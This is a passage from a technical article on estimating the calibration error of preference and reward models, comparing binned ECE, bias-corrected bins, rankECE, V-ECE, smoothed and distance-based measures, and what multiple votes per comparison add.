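| 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With five bins, the ECE is only 0.05 because the predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 share a bin and their errors cancel. With six bins, they fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so the gap of 0.35 between each prediction and its vote frequency is counted, and the ECE rises to 0.225. Collecting more votes would not correct the five-bin result.

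The calibration error missed in the middle bin equals the share of comparisons in that bin times the average gap that splitting it at 0.5 would reveal. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the middle of 15 equal-width bins contains every comparison whose two rewards differ by less than about 0.13. With five bins, the limit is about 0.41. The missed error can be large when a model's predictions cluster around 0.5, as they do for one of the smaller models in *RewardUQ*. With B equal-mass bins, the middle bin holds 1/B of the rows, so the 11 bins from Sturges' rule would exempt the 9% of comparisons closest to 0.5 from the error measurement.

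Fifteen equal-width bins are a common default in research on image classifiers, where testers usually bin by confidence and the problem doesn't arise. Anyone who applies this default to a symmetrised test set should either use an even number of bins instead or bin the original comparisons by confidence. The monotone sweep tries both odd and even numbers of bins, so it should also bin by confidence.

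### What to report with an ECE

Readers need the number of comparisons, n, and the number of votes on each, because symmetrised rows overstate the amount of data. They also need the number of bins, B, and the type of bin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* puts the number of bins in the metric's name, "ECE-10", a practice that is easy to copy. For preference data, readers also need to know whether the B bins cover the full range from 0 to 1 or only confidences from 0.5 to 1, since ten bins over the full range correspond to five over the upper half. If many predictions are identical or lie on a boundary, the rule for assigning them to bins matters too. It is best to fix all of this before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the bins that make a model look good.

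The ECE also needs a confidence interval. Testers usually bootstrap one, but in simulations Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for the squared calibration error contained the true value too rarely, especially when the error was small. Their own interval accounts for the estimate behaving differently when the true error is zero. If it includes zero, the test data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. Even this interval can miss the true error if the bins are too wide. For a calibration curve of bounded slope, their guarantee requires the number of bins, B, to grow faster than the fourth root of n.

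A plot of the ECE against the number of bins, B, shows how much the result depends on that choice. A second line with the average ECE from artificial votes makes the plot easier to interpret, because it shows how much of any rise chance alone would produce. On a symmetrised test set, the plot should use only even values of B, because odd values create a middle bin that can make the curve zigzag.

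## Estimators that correct for binning or avoid it

Plotting the ECE against the number of bins shows its two biases but doesn't remove them. Other estimators remove at least one of them, though their results are often noisier.

Most of these estimators are built from *residuals*, the vote minus the predicted probability, Y − f. We list the model's favoured answer first in every comparison to keep swapped copies out of the calculations. Then f is the model's confidence, and Y is 1 if the judge agreed and 0 otherwise. If the model gives both answers 0.5, we pick the order at random.

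### Bias-corrected bins

Meteorologists call the squared calibration error "reliability". Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual binned estimate overstates it and proposed a correction. The tester sorts comparisons into bins as before but subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance is expected to add:

corrected squared gap = (v − f̄)² − v(1 − v)/(n_k − 1),

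where v is the bin's vote frequency, f̄ its average prediction and n_k its number of comparisons. The estimate is the sum of these values, each weighted by the bin's share of comparisons.

Chance adds p(1 − p)/n_k on average, where p is the unknown average preference probability in the bin. Replacing p with v makes this term slightly too small on average, and dividing by n_k − 1 instead of n_k corrects this exactly.

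In the worked example, one confidence bin held 400 comparisons with an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. The squared gap is 0.0100, and subtracting the correction of 0.78 × 0.22 / 399 = 0.0004 gives 0.0096. Across both bins, the correction lowers the squared estimate from 0.0050 to 0.0045, a small change because the bins are large.

In small bins, the correction can exceed the squared gap. Suppose a bin has 25 comparisons with an average confidence of 0.70, and the judges agree with the model 18 times, a rate of 0.72. The squared gap is 0.02² = 0.0004, but the correction is 0.72 × 0.28 / 24 = 0.0084, so the corrected value is −0.0080. The true squared error of a perfectly calibrated model is zero, so an estimate that is right on average must be negative on some test sets to balance those where it is positive. With ten equally filled bins, the estimate for such a model is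 negative about 56% of the time.

A tester who needs a nonnegative estimate can replace a negative total with zero. Replacing each bin's negative value with zero is a mistake, because it keeps the bins that chance pushed up and discards the ones that offset them. For a perfectly calibrated model, this brings back almost half of the bias.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 artificial data sets of 250 forecasts each, with a true squared error of 0.034. The uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012 on average, which is small enough to be due to chance in 100 trials. With or without the correction, single estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the correction reduced the average squared deviation from the true value by only 5%.

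The correction matters more when a forecaster is nearly calibrated. Siegert also examined ten years of daily forecasts of whether the maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. With ten bins, the correction lowered the estimated calibration error from 0.0009 to 0.0004. More than half of the apparent error was therefore the expected effect of chance, and the rest was less than one standard error from zero.

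Overstated calibration error also makes recalibration look more useful than it is. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012) found that the uncorrected calculation overstates how much a forecaster could improve their score by recalibrating.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction reduces the number of votes needed to estimate the squared error to within half its true value. That number is roughly proportional to the number of bins, B, without the correction, but to √B with it, because the chance errors left in different bins partly cancel. Going from 10 to 1,000 bins therefore takes about 10 times as many votes with the correction and 100 times as many without it. Their proof assumes that the model gives every comparison in a bin the same prediction. This assumption is harmless in narrow bins, since the correction is too large by less than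 1% for a calibrated model whose predictions are spread over a bin of width 0.1.

Errors can still cancel within a bin after the correction. In the bin with predictions of 0.62 and 0.78, every prediction is off by 0.10, so the squared error is 0.01, but the corrected estimate averages almost exactly zero.

### RankECE

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins. Suppose a model gives two comparisons the same prediction s and different judges vote on them. Each residual, the vote minus s, has mean c(s) − s. Because the votes are independent, the product of the residuals has mean (c(s) − s)², the squared error at s. This product needs no correction for chance because the noise in one vote is independent of the noise in the other and averages out.

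Reward models rarely repeat a prediction, so rankECE uses neighbours instead. The tester sorts the n comparisons by prediction, multiplies each residual by the next one, adds up the n − 1 products and divides by n. Here is the calculation for five comparisons:

| Confidence | Vote | Residual | Product with next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
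| 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | |

The products add up to 0.03, so rankECE is 0.03 / 5 = 0.006. If the last vote had been 1, its residual would be 0.10 and rankECE would be 0.046, so a single vote can change the estimate a lot in a sample this small.

RankECE is closely related to bias-corrected binning. If all comparisons in a bin have the same prediction, the corrected squared gap equals the average product of residuals over every pair in the bin. RankECE uses only neighbouring pairs, whose predictions are nearly equal, so opposite errors have little chance to cancel. But it is much noisier, because 1,000 comparisons have only 999 neighbouring pairs, while ten bins of 100 contain 49,500 pairs.

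#### Why it doesn't overstate the error on average

Write g(s) = c(s) − s, as before. Given the predictions, the expected product for two neighbours is g(f_i) × g(f_{i+1}). The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. When we add up these averages, each comparison's g² counts once, except that the first and last count half. The expected sum is therefore at most the sum of all the g², and dividing by n gives

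expected rankECE ≤ squared calibration error.

Chatterjee and Barber also bound the shortfall. If V is the total variation of g, the sum of all its rises and falls, then

squared calibration error − expected rankECE ≤ (V + 1)/n.

With 1,000 comparisons and V = 0.1, the bound is 0.0011. The proof allows for gaps as large as 1. If the gap never exceeds M, the same steps give a bound of M(V + M)/n, which is 0.00002 for M = 0.1. Bias is therefore negligible for any smooth calibration curve. The bound doesn't help when V is very large, as it must be in the populations used to prove that no estimator works everywhere.

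In the bin with predictions of 0.62 and 0.78, only one pair of neighbours has different predictions. With 100 comparisons, the expected rankECE is 0.0097, close to the true value of 0.01 that binning misses.

#### How noisy it is

Those 100 comparisons would still be too few to detect the error. For a calibrated model and preference probabilities near 0.7, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.21/√n, or 0.021 for n = 100.

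With 1,000 comparisons, rankECE has a standard error of 0.0066, compared with 0.0009 for a bias-corrected estimator with ten bins. A model that is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere has a squared error of 0.0025, which the binned estimator will usually detect but rankECE usually won't. RankECE would need about 19,000 comparisons to detect it half the time with a 5% false alarm rate. This is a serious drawback for preference data, where judges often disagree and broad overconfidence is the most likely fault.

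To test calibration, Chatterjee and Barber multiply rankECE by √n and divide by the square root of the average of f²(1 − f)². For a calibrated model and a large n, the result follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 rejects calibration at the 5% level. In their simulations with small samples, this test detected errors about as often as the best version of an established kernel-based test, which multiplies the residuals of each pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. For 500 cases, their test took 0.025 milliseconds and the kernel-based test took about 60.

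#### Experiments

The advantage of rankECE is clearest when the calibration curve changes direction often. Chatterjee and Barber construct a model whose calibration gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 in regular waves, so its squared calibration error is 0.04. For 25 waves and 2,000 comparisons, their bounds put the expected rankECE between 0.0295 and 0.04. With ten bins and unlimited votes, the squared binned error is at most 0.016.

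They also simulated nine calibration curves, from a straight line to a sine wave of rising frequency, and compared rankECE with the uncorrected squared ECE. They used 10, n^(1/3), √n or n/20 bins and averaged the ratio of each estimate to the true squared error over 100 repetitions. RankECE's average ratio approached 1 quickly for every curve. Ten bins were too few for the curves with many waves, and √n and n^(1/3) bins needed much larger samples.

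With n/20 bins, the estimate stayed too high however large the sample was, because each bin always held about 20 votes. For one of the smooth curves, a quadratic with a true squared error of 0.035, chance adds about 0.010, so the estimate settles near 1.29 times the true value.

The tests on real data used 50,000 Amazon product reviews, which four pretrained language models classified as positive or negative. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and again averaged over 100 repetitions. Overall, RankECE was closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were. Using ten bins worked well for two of the models but not the other two, and estimates with n/20 bins were again too high. Tests on Yelp reviews led to the same conclusions.

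These experiments are less favourable to rankECE than they seem. Averages over 100 repetitions show bias but not the noise in a single estimate, and a tester with one test set has only one estimate. The researchers also did not correct the competing binned estimators for bias. Subtracting v(1 − v)/(n_k − 1) would have removed most of the excess with n/20 bins. They did use a bias-corrected binned estimate on all 50,000 reviews as their reference value.

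#### Swapped copies and ties

RankECE relies on neighbouring votes being independent, but the votes for a comparison and its swapped copy are not. If a comparison has the residual Y − f, its copy has −(Y − f), so the product of the two residuals is −(Y − f)², which is never positive.

In a symmetrised test set without ties, this happens once. The least confident comparison and its copy are adjacent in the middle of the sorted list, and every other product appears twice. With 1,000 comparisons, that one pair lowers the result by only about 0.0001. The test is affected more, because the copies double n without adding information, which raises a nominal false alarm rate of 5% to about 12%.

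Ties can substantially bias rankECE. Suppose an AI judge answers 0.5 for every comparison and the software stores each copy directly after its original. Half of all products are then −0.25, and rankECE is near −0.125 even though the judge has no calibration error on that test set. Leaving out the copies and sorting the original comparisons by confidence avoids this bias. Sorting by the probability of the answer the voter chose would not work, because every vote would be 1 and every product positive or zero.

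For ordinary ties, Chatterjee and Barber either put tied comparisons in random order or average over all possible orders. Averaging is nearly equivalent to using bias-corrected bins with one bin per stated value, so the two estimators give almost the same result for an AI judge that uses only a few values.

### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the absolute error with the help of a *recalibration function*, ĉ(s), which is a fitted guess at the calibration curve. Any method that predicts votes from the model's predictions can supply it. The steps are:

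1. Divide the comparisons at random into five parts.
2. Fit ĉ on four of the parts.
3. For each comparison in the remaining part, check whether ĉ(f) is above or below f. If it is above, record Y − f. If it is below, record f − Y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other parts, and average all the recorded values.

The fit determines only the sign of each residual. In the worked example, a reasonable fit would be below the model's confidence everywhere. V-ECE would then be the average confidence minus the accuracy, 0.724 − 0.66 = 0.064, the same as the ECE.

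Averaging the distance between ĉ(f) and f is simpler, but it counts errors in the fit as calibration error. The ECE does this with a fit that is constant in each bin. Suppose a model predicts 0.70, the calibration curve is also at 0.70, and the fit is at 0.74 by chance. This method gives an error of 0.04. V-ECE instead uses Y − 0.70 for votes not used in the fit, and these differences average zero.

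#### How errors in the fit bias the result

If ĉ(f) is on the same side of f as the true curve, the recorded value has the correct mean, |c(f) − f|. If it is on the wrong side, the mean is −|c(f) − f|. Errors in the fit can therefore only lower the expected estimate, and the shortfall is twice the calibration error on the comparisons where ĉ(f) is on the wrong side. These errors are most likely where the model is nearly calibrated, which is also where they lower the estimate least.

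For squared error, V-ECE instead subtracts the Brier score of ĉ(f) from that of f, again on held-out votes. This makes the estimate depend on the size of the fitting error. Suppose the model predicts 0.70, the true curve is at 0.66 and the fit is at 0.60. The fit and the true curve are both below the prediction, so the absolute version correctly averages 0.04. The squared version should average 0.04² = 0.0016, but the fit is off by 0.06, so it averages 0.0016 − 0.06² = −0.0020.

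Some bias is unavoidable when estimating absolute error. Berta and colleagues consider a model that always predicts 0.5 for an event with unknown probability θ, so its error is |θ − 0.5|. With n votes, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ. But |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so it is not a polynomial, and no estimator can be unbiased for every θ. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, which is why a simple subtraction can remove the bias from estimates of squared gaps.

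Step 3 can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately. When f is the model's confidence, the values recorded where ĉ(f) is below f measure overconfidence, and the others measure underconfidence. The two add up to the total error. If a tester uses a symmetrised test set, a comparison and its copy must go into the same part of the data, or ĉ will be scored on a vote it was fitted to.

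#### A benchmark with known errors

To compare estimators on realistic data, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers on 22 data sets. They fitted a calibration curve to each classifier's real results, declared this curve to be the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. Test sets had between about 950 and 9,600 cases, and the median true error was 0.012. Some of their results for absolute error were:

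| Estimator | Median ratio to true error | Share of estimates too high | Total deviation relative to total true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Distance to an isotonic fit | 1.40 | 93% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| Distance to a kernel fit | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |

V-ECE was the most accurate of these, but only modestly more accurate than 15 equal-mass bins. Its default recalibration function, which adjusts a temperature-scaled prediction with many small decision trees, was no better than a three-parameter curve. This is consistent with the theory, because a crude fit often gets the side right.

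For squared error, the text describes V-ECE as significantly more accurate than bias-corrected bins, but the detailed results show no significant difference. Both had a total deviation of 25%. V-ECE's median estimate was about half the true squared error, while the median estimate from the bias-corrected bins was 97% of it.

V-ECE was also worse than the plain ECE at ranking models. On each data set, the researchers ranked eight models by true and by estimated absolute error. The average rank correlation was 0.66 for V-ECE and 0.79 for the ECE with equal-width bins. An upward bias that all eight models share doesn't change their order. This applies less to preference models whose confidence differs a lot, because chance inflates their ECEs by different amounts.

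### Kernel, isotonic and smoothed estimators

A kernel estimator replaces bins with weighted averages. To estimate c(0.70), it averages the votes on all other comparisons, with most weight on those with predictions near 0.70. The version in the benchmark, by Popordanoska and colleagues (2022), then takes the average distance between this curve and the predictions. The width of the weighting, or bandwidth, corresponds to the bin width. A narrow bandwidth leaves few effective votes at each point, so chance inflates the distance. In the benchmark, the bandwidth was chosen to match the distribution of the predictions, without using the votes, which may explain why the estimator's median estimate was more than double the true error.

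Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) draw reliability diagrams with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. It sorts comparisons by prediction and merges neighbouring groups whenever the vote frequency drops from one to the next. In the table of five comparisons, the votes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The last vote is lower than the two before it, so the method merges all three, and the fitted curve is 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3. Testers don't have to choose a number of bins, so different testers get the same diagram. Like the monotone sweep, the method assumes that the vote frequency never falls as the prediction rises.

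The diagram comes with a calibration measure, the Brier score of the predictions minus that of the fitted curve. In the five comparisons, this is 0.321 − 0.133 = 0.187, compared with a rankECE of 0.006. The measure is never negative and tends to be too high, because it scores the curve on the same votes used to fit it. In the benchmark, its median value was 4.3 times the true squared error. Scoring isotonic fits on held-out votes, as V-ECE does, produced an underestimate instead, with a median ratio of 0.21. The isotonic diagram still shows the shape of the error well, but its summary number needs careful interpretation on small test sets.

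Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, smooths the residuals instead of the votes. It spreads each residual over nearby predictions with a bell curve, adds up the results at every point and averages the absolute value of the sum. The width of the bell curve is set equal to the final estimate, so the tester doesn't have to choose it. If the estimate is 0.05, positive and negative errors at predictions less than about 0.05 apart have largely cancelled. This is deliberate, because smooth ECE is designed to measure a different quantity from the true calibration error. Its ratio of 1.43 in the benchmark therefore only partly reflects its accuracy.

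### Measures with a different target

That quantity is the *distance from calibration*, which Błasiok and colleagues defined in 2023 as the distance from a model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. In the earlier example, the model's predictions are spread between 0.49 and 0.51, and all judges prefer the first answer when the prediction is above 0.50 and the second when it is below. The model's true calibration error is about 0.495. Changing every prediction to 0.5 would make the model perfectly calibrated and would move the predictions by only 0.005 on average, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.005.

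Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The distance is the size of the smallest change that would make the model calibrated. It doesn't show that the calibrated model would be useful, and here the change would lose a perfect ranking. A developer who sends comparisons with confidence below 0.9 to human reviewers would also end up sending every comparison, although the model always favours the right answer.

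Listing the favoured answer first changes the distance to about 0.495. Every confidence in this example is between 0.50 and 0.51, and every judge agrees with the model, so the only calibrated prediction is 1. On a symmetrised test set, errors on the two sides of 0.5 can cancel in distance-based and smoothed measures, much as they do with an odd number of bins.

The targets differ in which errors can cancel. If we multiply each residual by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the prediction, and average the products, the largest average over all such weights is the true calibration error. If the weights may change only gradually as the prediction changes, the largest average is closely related to the distance from calibration. Gradual weights are easier to handle with limited data because they can't follow a calibration curve that jumps back and forth between neighbouring predictions.

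Rossellini and colleagues (2025) ask whether a measure can be both testable and actionable. Chatterjee and Barber explain that a measure is testable if it can be estimated from a finite sample without assumptions about the population, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. The true calibration error is actionable but not testable. Rossellini and colleagues propose *cutoff calibration*, which gives a weight of 1 to all predictions in one interval and 0 to the rest, and uses the interval whose average has the largest absolute value. For the model with predictions between 0.49 and 0.51, the interval from 0.50 to 0.51 gives about 0.25, so cutoff calibration detects the problem that the distance misses.

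Chatterjee and Barber prove that rankECE has both properties too. Suppose a developer acts whenever f is at least some threshold, and someone proposes to transform the predictions first with a function that only rises or only falls. The transformation can lower the average cost of wrong decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most

√(expected rankECE + 16/n).

With 1,000 comparisons, this limit is at least 0.126 even if the expected rankECE is zero, which is too loose to reassure most developers. With 100,000, it can be as low as 0.013.

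The next table compares the methods.

| Method | What it measures | What the tester chooses or assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Absolute calibration error | Number and type of bins | Opposite errors cancel in bins, and chance adds error |
| Bias-corrected bins | Squared calibration error | Bins with similar predictions | Opposite errors still cancel |
| RankECE | Squared calibration error | Curve changes little between neighbours | Very noisy when judges disagree |
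| V-ECE | Absolute or squared calibration error | Recalibration method | Too low if the fit is poor, especially for squared error |
| Kernel fit | Absolute or squared calibration error | Bandwidth | Chance adds error |
| Isotonic fit | Squared calibration error | Curve never falls | Too high if scored on the votes used for the fit |
| Smooth ECE | A smoothed error tied to distance from calibration | Nothing | Nearby opposite errors cancel by design |
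| Distance from calibration | Distance to the nearest calibrated model | Form of the test set | Can be tiny when predictions are far from the vote frequencies |
| Cutoff calibration | Largest average residual over one interval | Nothing | Errors that often change sign cancel |

Only methods with the same entry in the second column estimate the same quantity, so a smooth ECE of 0.03 and an ECE of 0.06 on the same votes can both be accurate. Squared estimates also need care because their square roots are usually larger than the absolute error. In the worked example, the bias-corrected estimate of 0.0045 has a square root of 0.067, while the ECE is 0.064.

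For a preference test with about 1,000 comparisons and one vote each, bias-corrected binning with few enough bins to limit noise is the best choice for estimating squared error. V-ECE is a good choice for absolute error, particularly if an overestimate would be harmful. RankECE becomes useful with tens of thousands of comparisons. At that size, a RankECE value well above the bias-corrected estimate would suggest that the binned estimate misses some errors.

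## What several votes on the same comparison add

The estimators described so far need only one vote per comparison, but none of them measures pointwise error, the average squared distance between f(x) and p*(x). A second vote on each comparison makes it possible to estimate this error. With more votes, a tester can also check the model's prediction directly against each comparison's vote share, but a share from a few votes is a noisy estimate of p*(x).

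### How noisy a vote share is

Suppose m judges, drawn independently from the population, each vote once on a comparison. The share who choose the first answer has a mean of p* and a variance of p*(1 − p*)/m. Li and colleagues prove this without assuming that judges are consistent. The result holds either way because each vote comes from a newly drawn judge. For p* = 0.7 and ten votes, the variance is 0.021, and the share will be at most 0.5 or at least 0.9 in about three comparisons out of ten.

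This noise inflates the squared distance between predictions and vote shares:

E[(f − share)²] = (f − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)/m.

A model that correctly predicts 0.7 therefore has an expected squared error of 0.021 against ten-vote shares. The extra term is at most 0.25/m, or 0.025 for ten votes. It is the same for every model tested on the same comparisons, so it hides how close a model is to p* but doesn't favour one model over another. With m = 1, the formula gives the expected Brier score.

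A tester can estimate the extra term and subtract it, much as Ferro and Fricker do for bins. For a comparison with m votes and vote share v, the estimate is v(1 − v)/(m − 1), which requires at least two votes.

### Pointwise error from two votes

With exactly two votes, the corrected squared distance simplifies to the product of the two residuals, and its mean is

E[(Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f)] = (p* − f)².

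As with rankECE, this works because the two votes are independent. But here both votes are on the same comparison, so averaging the products over all comparisons estimates pointwise error instead of squared calibration error. This estimate needs no bins or assumptions about the calibration curve.

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 1,000 comparisons with two votes each. The product is 0.09 if both votes go to the first answer, −0.21 if the votes split, and 0.49 if both go to the second. The table shows the expected counts for the three earlier populations, which all had a Brier score of 0.21.

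| Preference probabilities | Both votes for first answer | Split votes | Both votes for second answer | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 490 | 420 | 90 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 530 | 340 | 130 | 0.04 |
| 70% equal to 1, 30% equal to 0 | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0.21 |

The standard error of the average product is at most about 0.007, so 1,000 pairs of votes are enough to tell these populations apart. Subtracting an estimate of the squared calibration error from the average product gives an estimate of the variance of p* among comparisons with the same prediction, which we can't get from only one vote per comparison.

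Two votes also distinguish the two worlds in the example with a billion slivers. Votes on the same comparison always agree in the world where all judges take the same side, and agree only half the time in the world of coin flips. The average product still doesn't show how much of the pointwise error is calibration error. It gives only an upper bound on squared calibration error, which cannot exceed pointwise error.

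The identity requires the two votes to be independent once the comparison is fixed. Otherwise, their covariance is added to the result. Suppose the second judge copies the first in one comparison out of ten. With p* = 0.7, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.021, so a perfect model would seem to have a pointwise error of 0.021. Asking the same judge twice can add a much larger error. If seven people in ten always choose the first answer and the others never do, each judge's two votes always match, and a perfect model's apparent error is 0.21.

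### Models that predict pairs of votes

Developers can also train on pairs of responses, as Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) do in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their model learns to predict two independent responses to the same input, and it is given the first response before it predicts the second. If the model already predicts the true probability, the first response doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

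Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of comparison apart in the population that mixes 0.9 and 0.5. It should predict a 0.7 probability that the first vote goes to the first answer. Both votes go to that answer in 53% of comparisons, so if the first vote does, the model should raise its prediction for the second to 0.53/0.70, or about 0.757. Multiplying the first prediction by the increase gives the pointwise error, 0.7 × 0.057 ≈ 0.04. Johnson and colleagues prove that this calculation is correct on average for any model calibrated on pairs.

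They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs with more than 50 human labels each, using half of the images for evaluation. Their best pair model estimated its squared error, summed over the ten classes, at 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated its error from the spread of its predictions and got 0.014, when its actual error was 0.053. In a harder version with scrambled images and extra classes, the ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, so neither measure reflected the increase.

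Pairs also support a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the true probabilities. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that at most a share β of comparisons have an error of √(M/β) or more, where M is an upper confidence limit for the average product. For the mixed population and 1,000 pairs, M is about 0.05, so at most 10% of predictions are off by 0.7 or more. Every prediction is actually off by 0.2, so the guarantee is correct but of little use. It becomes tighter if the model can also estimate which of its predictions are least reliable.

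*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to k labels. In its example, a model gives every X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Two doctors reading the same scan will disagree half the time if all the scans are ambiguous, but never if half the scans clearly call for a cast and the rest clearly do not.

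*kth-order calibration* requires a model to predict how often each possible count of k labels occurs among the cases it groups together. Two votes per comparison determine the mean and variance of p* within a group, and each further vote adds one more moment. The extra moments can matter. Suppose a model again predicts 0.7, but p* is 0.8 in 80% of comparisons and 0.3 in the rest. The mean is 0.7 and the variance 0.04, the same as when p* is 0.9 in half of comparisons and 0.5 in the other half, so pairs of votes cannot separate the two populations. With the 0.8 and 0.3 mix, most predictions are off by only 0.1, but a fifth are off by 0.4 and favour the answer voters prefer less. Three votes per comparison can separate the populations, but the difference is small. All three votes would go to the first answer in 41.5% of comparisons with this mix and 42.7% with the equal mix.

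Ahdritz and colleagues also prove that the predicted counts approach the full distribution of p* at a rate of 1/√k. With k yes-or-no votes, the remaining error is at most 1/(2√k) on the probability scale, or 0.16 for ten votes and 0.05 for a hundred.

### Ensembles that match vote shares

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* represents disagreement with an ensemble of k reward models. The prediction f(x) is the weighted share of models that give the first answer the higher reward. The paper calls an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if E[(f − p*)²] ≤ ε. This condition limits pointwise error, so it is stricter than calibration in the usual sense.

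A small ensemble of reward functions can closely match the vote shares. If each of its k reward functions matches the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, the ensemble's prediction is a share of k votes, which has a variance of at most 1/(4k). The mean squared error averaged over all such random choices is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice must have an error within that bound. For eight reward functions, the bound is 0.031. The proof assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences that a reward function can express. It gives no method for finding the ensemble, and the paper proves that finding a perfect one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

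In practice, the researchers trained the reward models one at a time, each on the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones failed to explain. They started from the language model Llama-3-8B and used four datasets with several votes per comparison:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes | Source of votes | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | People | 63% |
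| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | People | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | People | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Reward models | 76% |

On all four, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single model that predicts only 0 or 1 could achieve. The gains levelled off at about six models.

A model that can predict only 0 or 1 is a weak baseline. Where judges split 70/30, the better of those two predictions has a squared error of 0.09, while a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.04. On MultiPref, the average majority share of 63% implies a mean squared error of at least 0.137 for any model limited to 0 and 1, and at most 0.065 for a constant 0.5. A fairer baseline would be a single Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote shares, because it can predict any probability.

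The researchers also checked whether the models in each ensemble had learned different preferences, by having them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. Rank correlations between models, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR. The models clearly differ, but low correlations could come from noisy training as well as from distinct human viewpoints.

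### Majority labels

Many datasets with several votes per comparison reduce them to one majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that testing calibration against such labels is a mistake. They say a model that predicts the human vote shares exactly should count as perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't when measured against majority labels. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree. If judges split 70/30 on every comparison, its ECE is 0.3.

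They demonstrated this on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each pair. Annotators chose whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An oracle that predicted the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The average fell so little because scaling made very large errors rarer but also left fewer predictions that matched the shares closely.

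Baan and colleagues propose judging each prediction by its distance from the vote share for that case. With two answers, their main measure is |f − share|. They present it as a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probability has the best expected score. That holds when the share equals p*, but not when the share comes from very few votes. With one vote and p* = 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an expected distance of 0.30. Expected squared distance is smallest when the prediction equals p*, even with one vote.

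Their objection applies to majority labels, not to calibration itself. If testers score the oracle against individual votes, the vote frequency among comparisons with a prediction of 0.7 is 0.7, so the oracle's true calibration error is zero. This group-level test is also the only one available when a dataset has one vote per comparison, because comparing a prediction with a single comparison's vote share requires many votes for that share to be meaningful. Calibrating to the majority still makes sense for forecasting the majority's verdict, but then the prediction for a 70/30 split should be near 1.

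### Training a judge on vote shares or single votes

This distinction affects how to read the results of Li and colleagues. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 training votes on the language models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. The model learned to write the vote share as a number, in one version after a written chain of reasoning.
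- **Reinforcement learning** used 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. The model wrote a probability and received a reward based on either the Brier score or the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded vote. Answers without a readable number received the minimum reward.

The untuned baseline converts the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" into a probability. The table covers the 1,000 test comparisons. "Squared error" is the average squared distance from the ten-vote share.

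| Method | Gemma squared error | Gemma ECE | Qwen squared error | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned scores | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 |
| Fine-tuning on shares | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 0.1033 | 0.1095 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 |
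| Reinforcement, log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 0.1472 |

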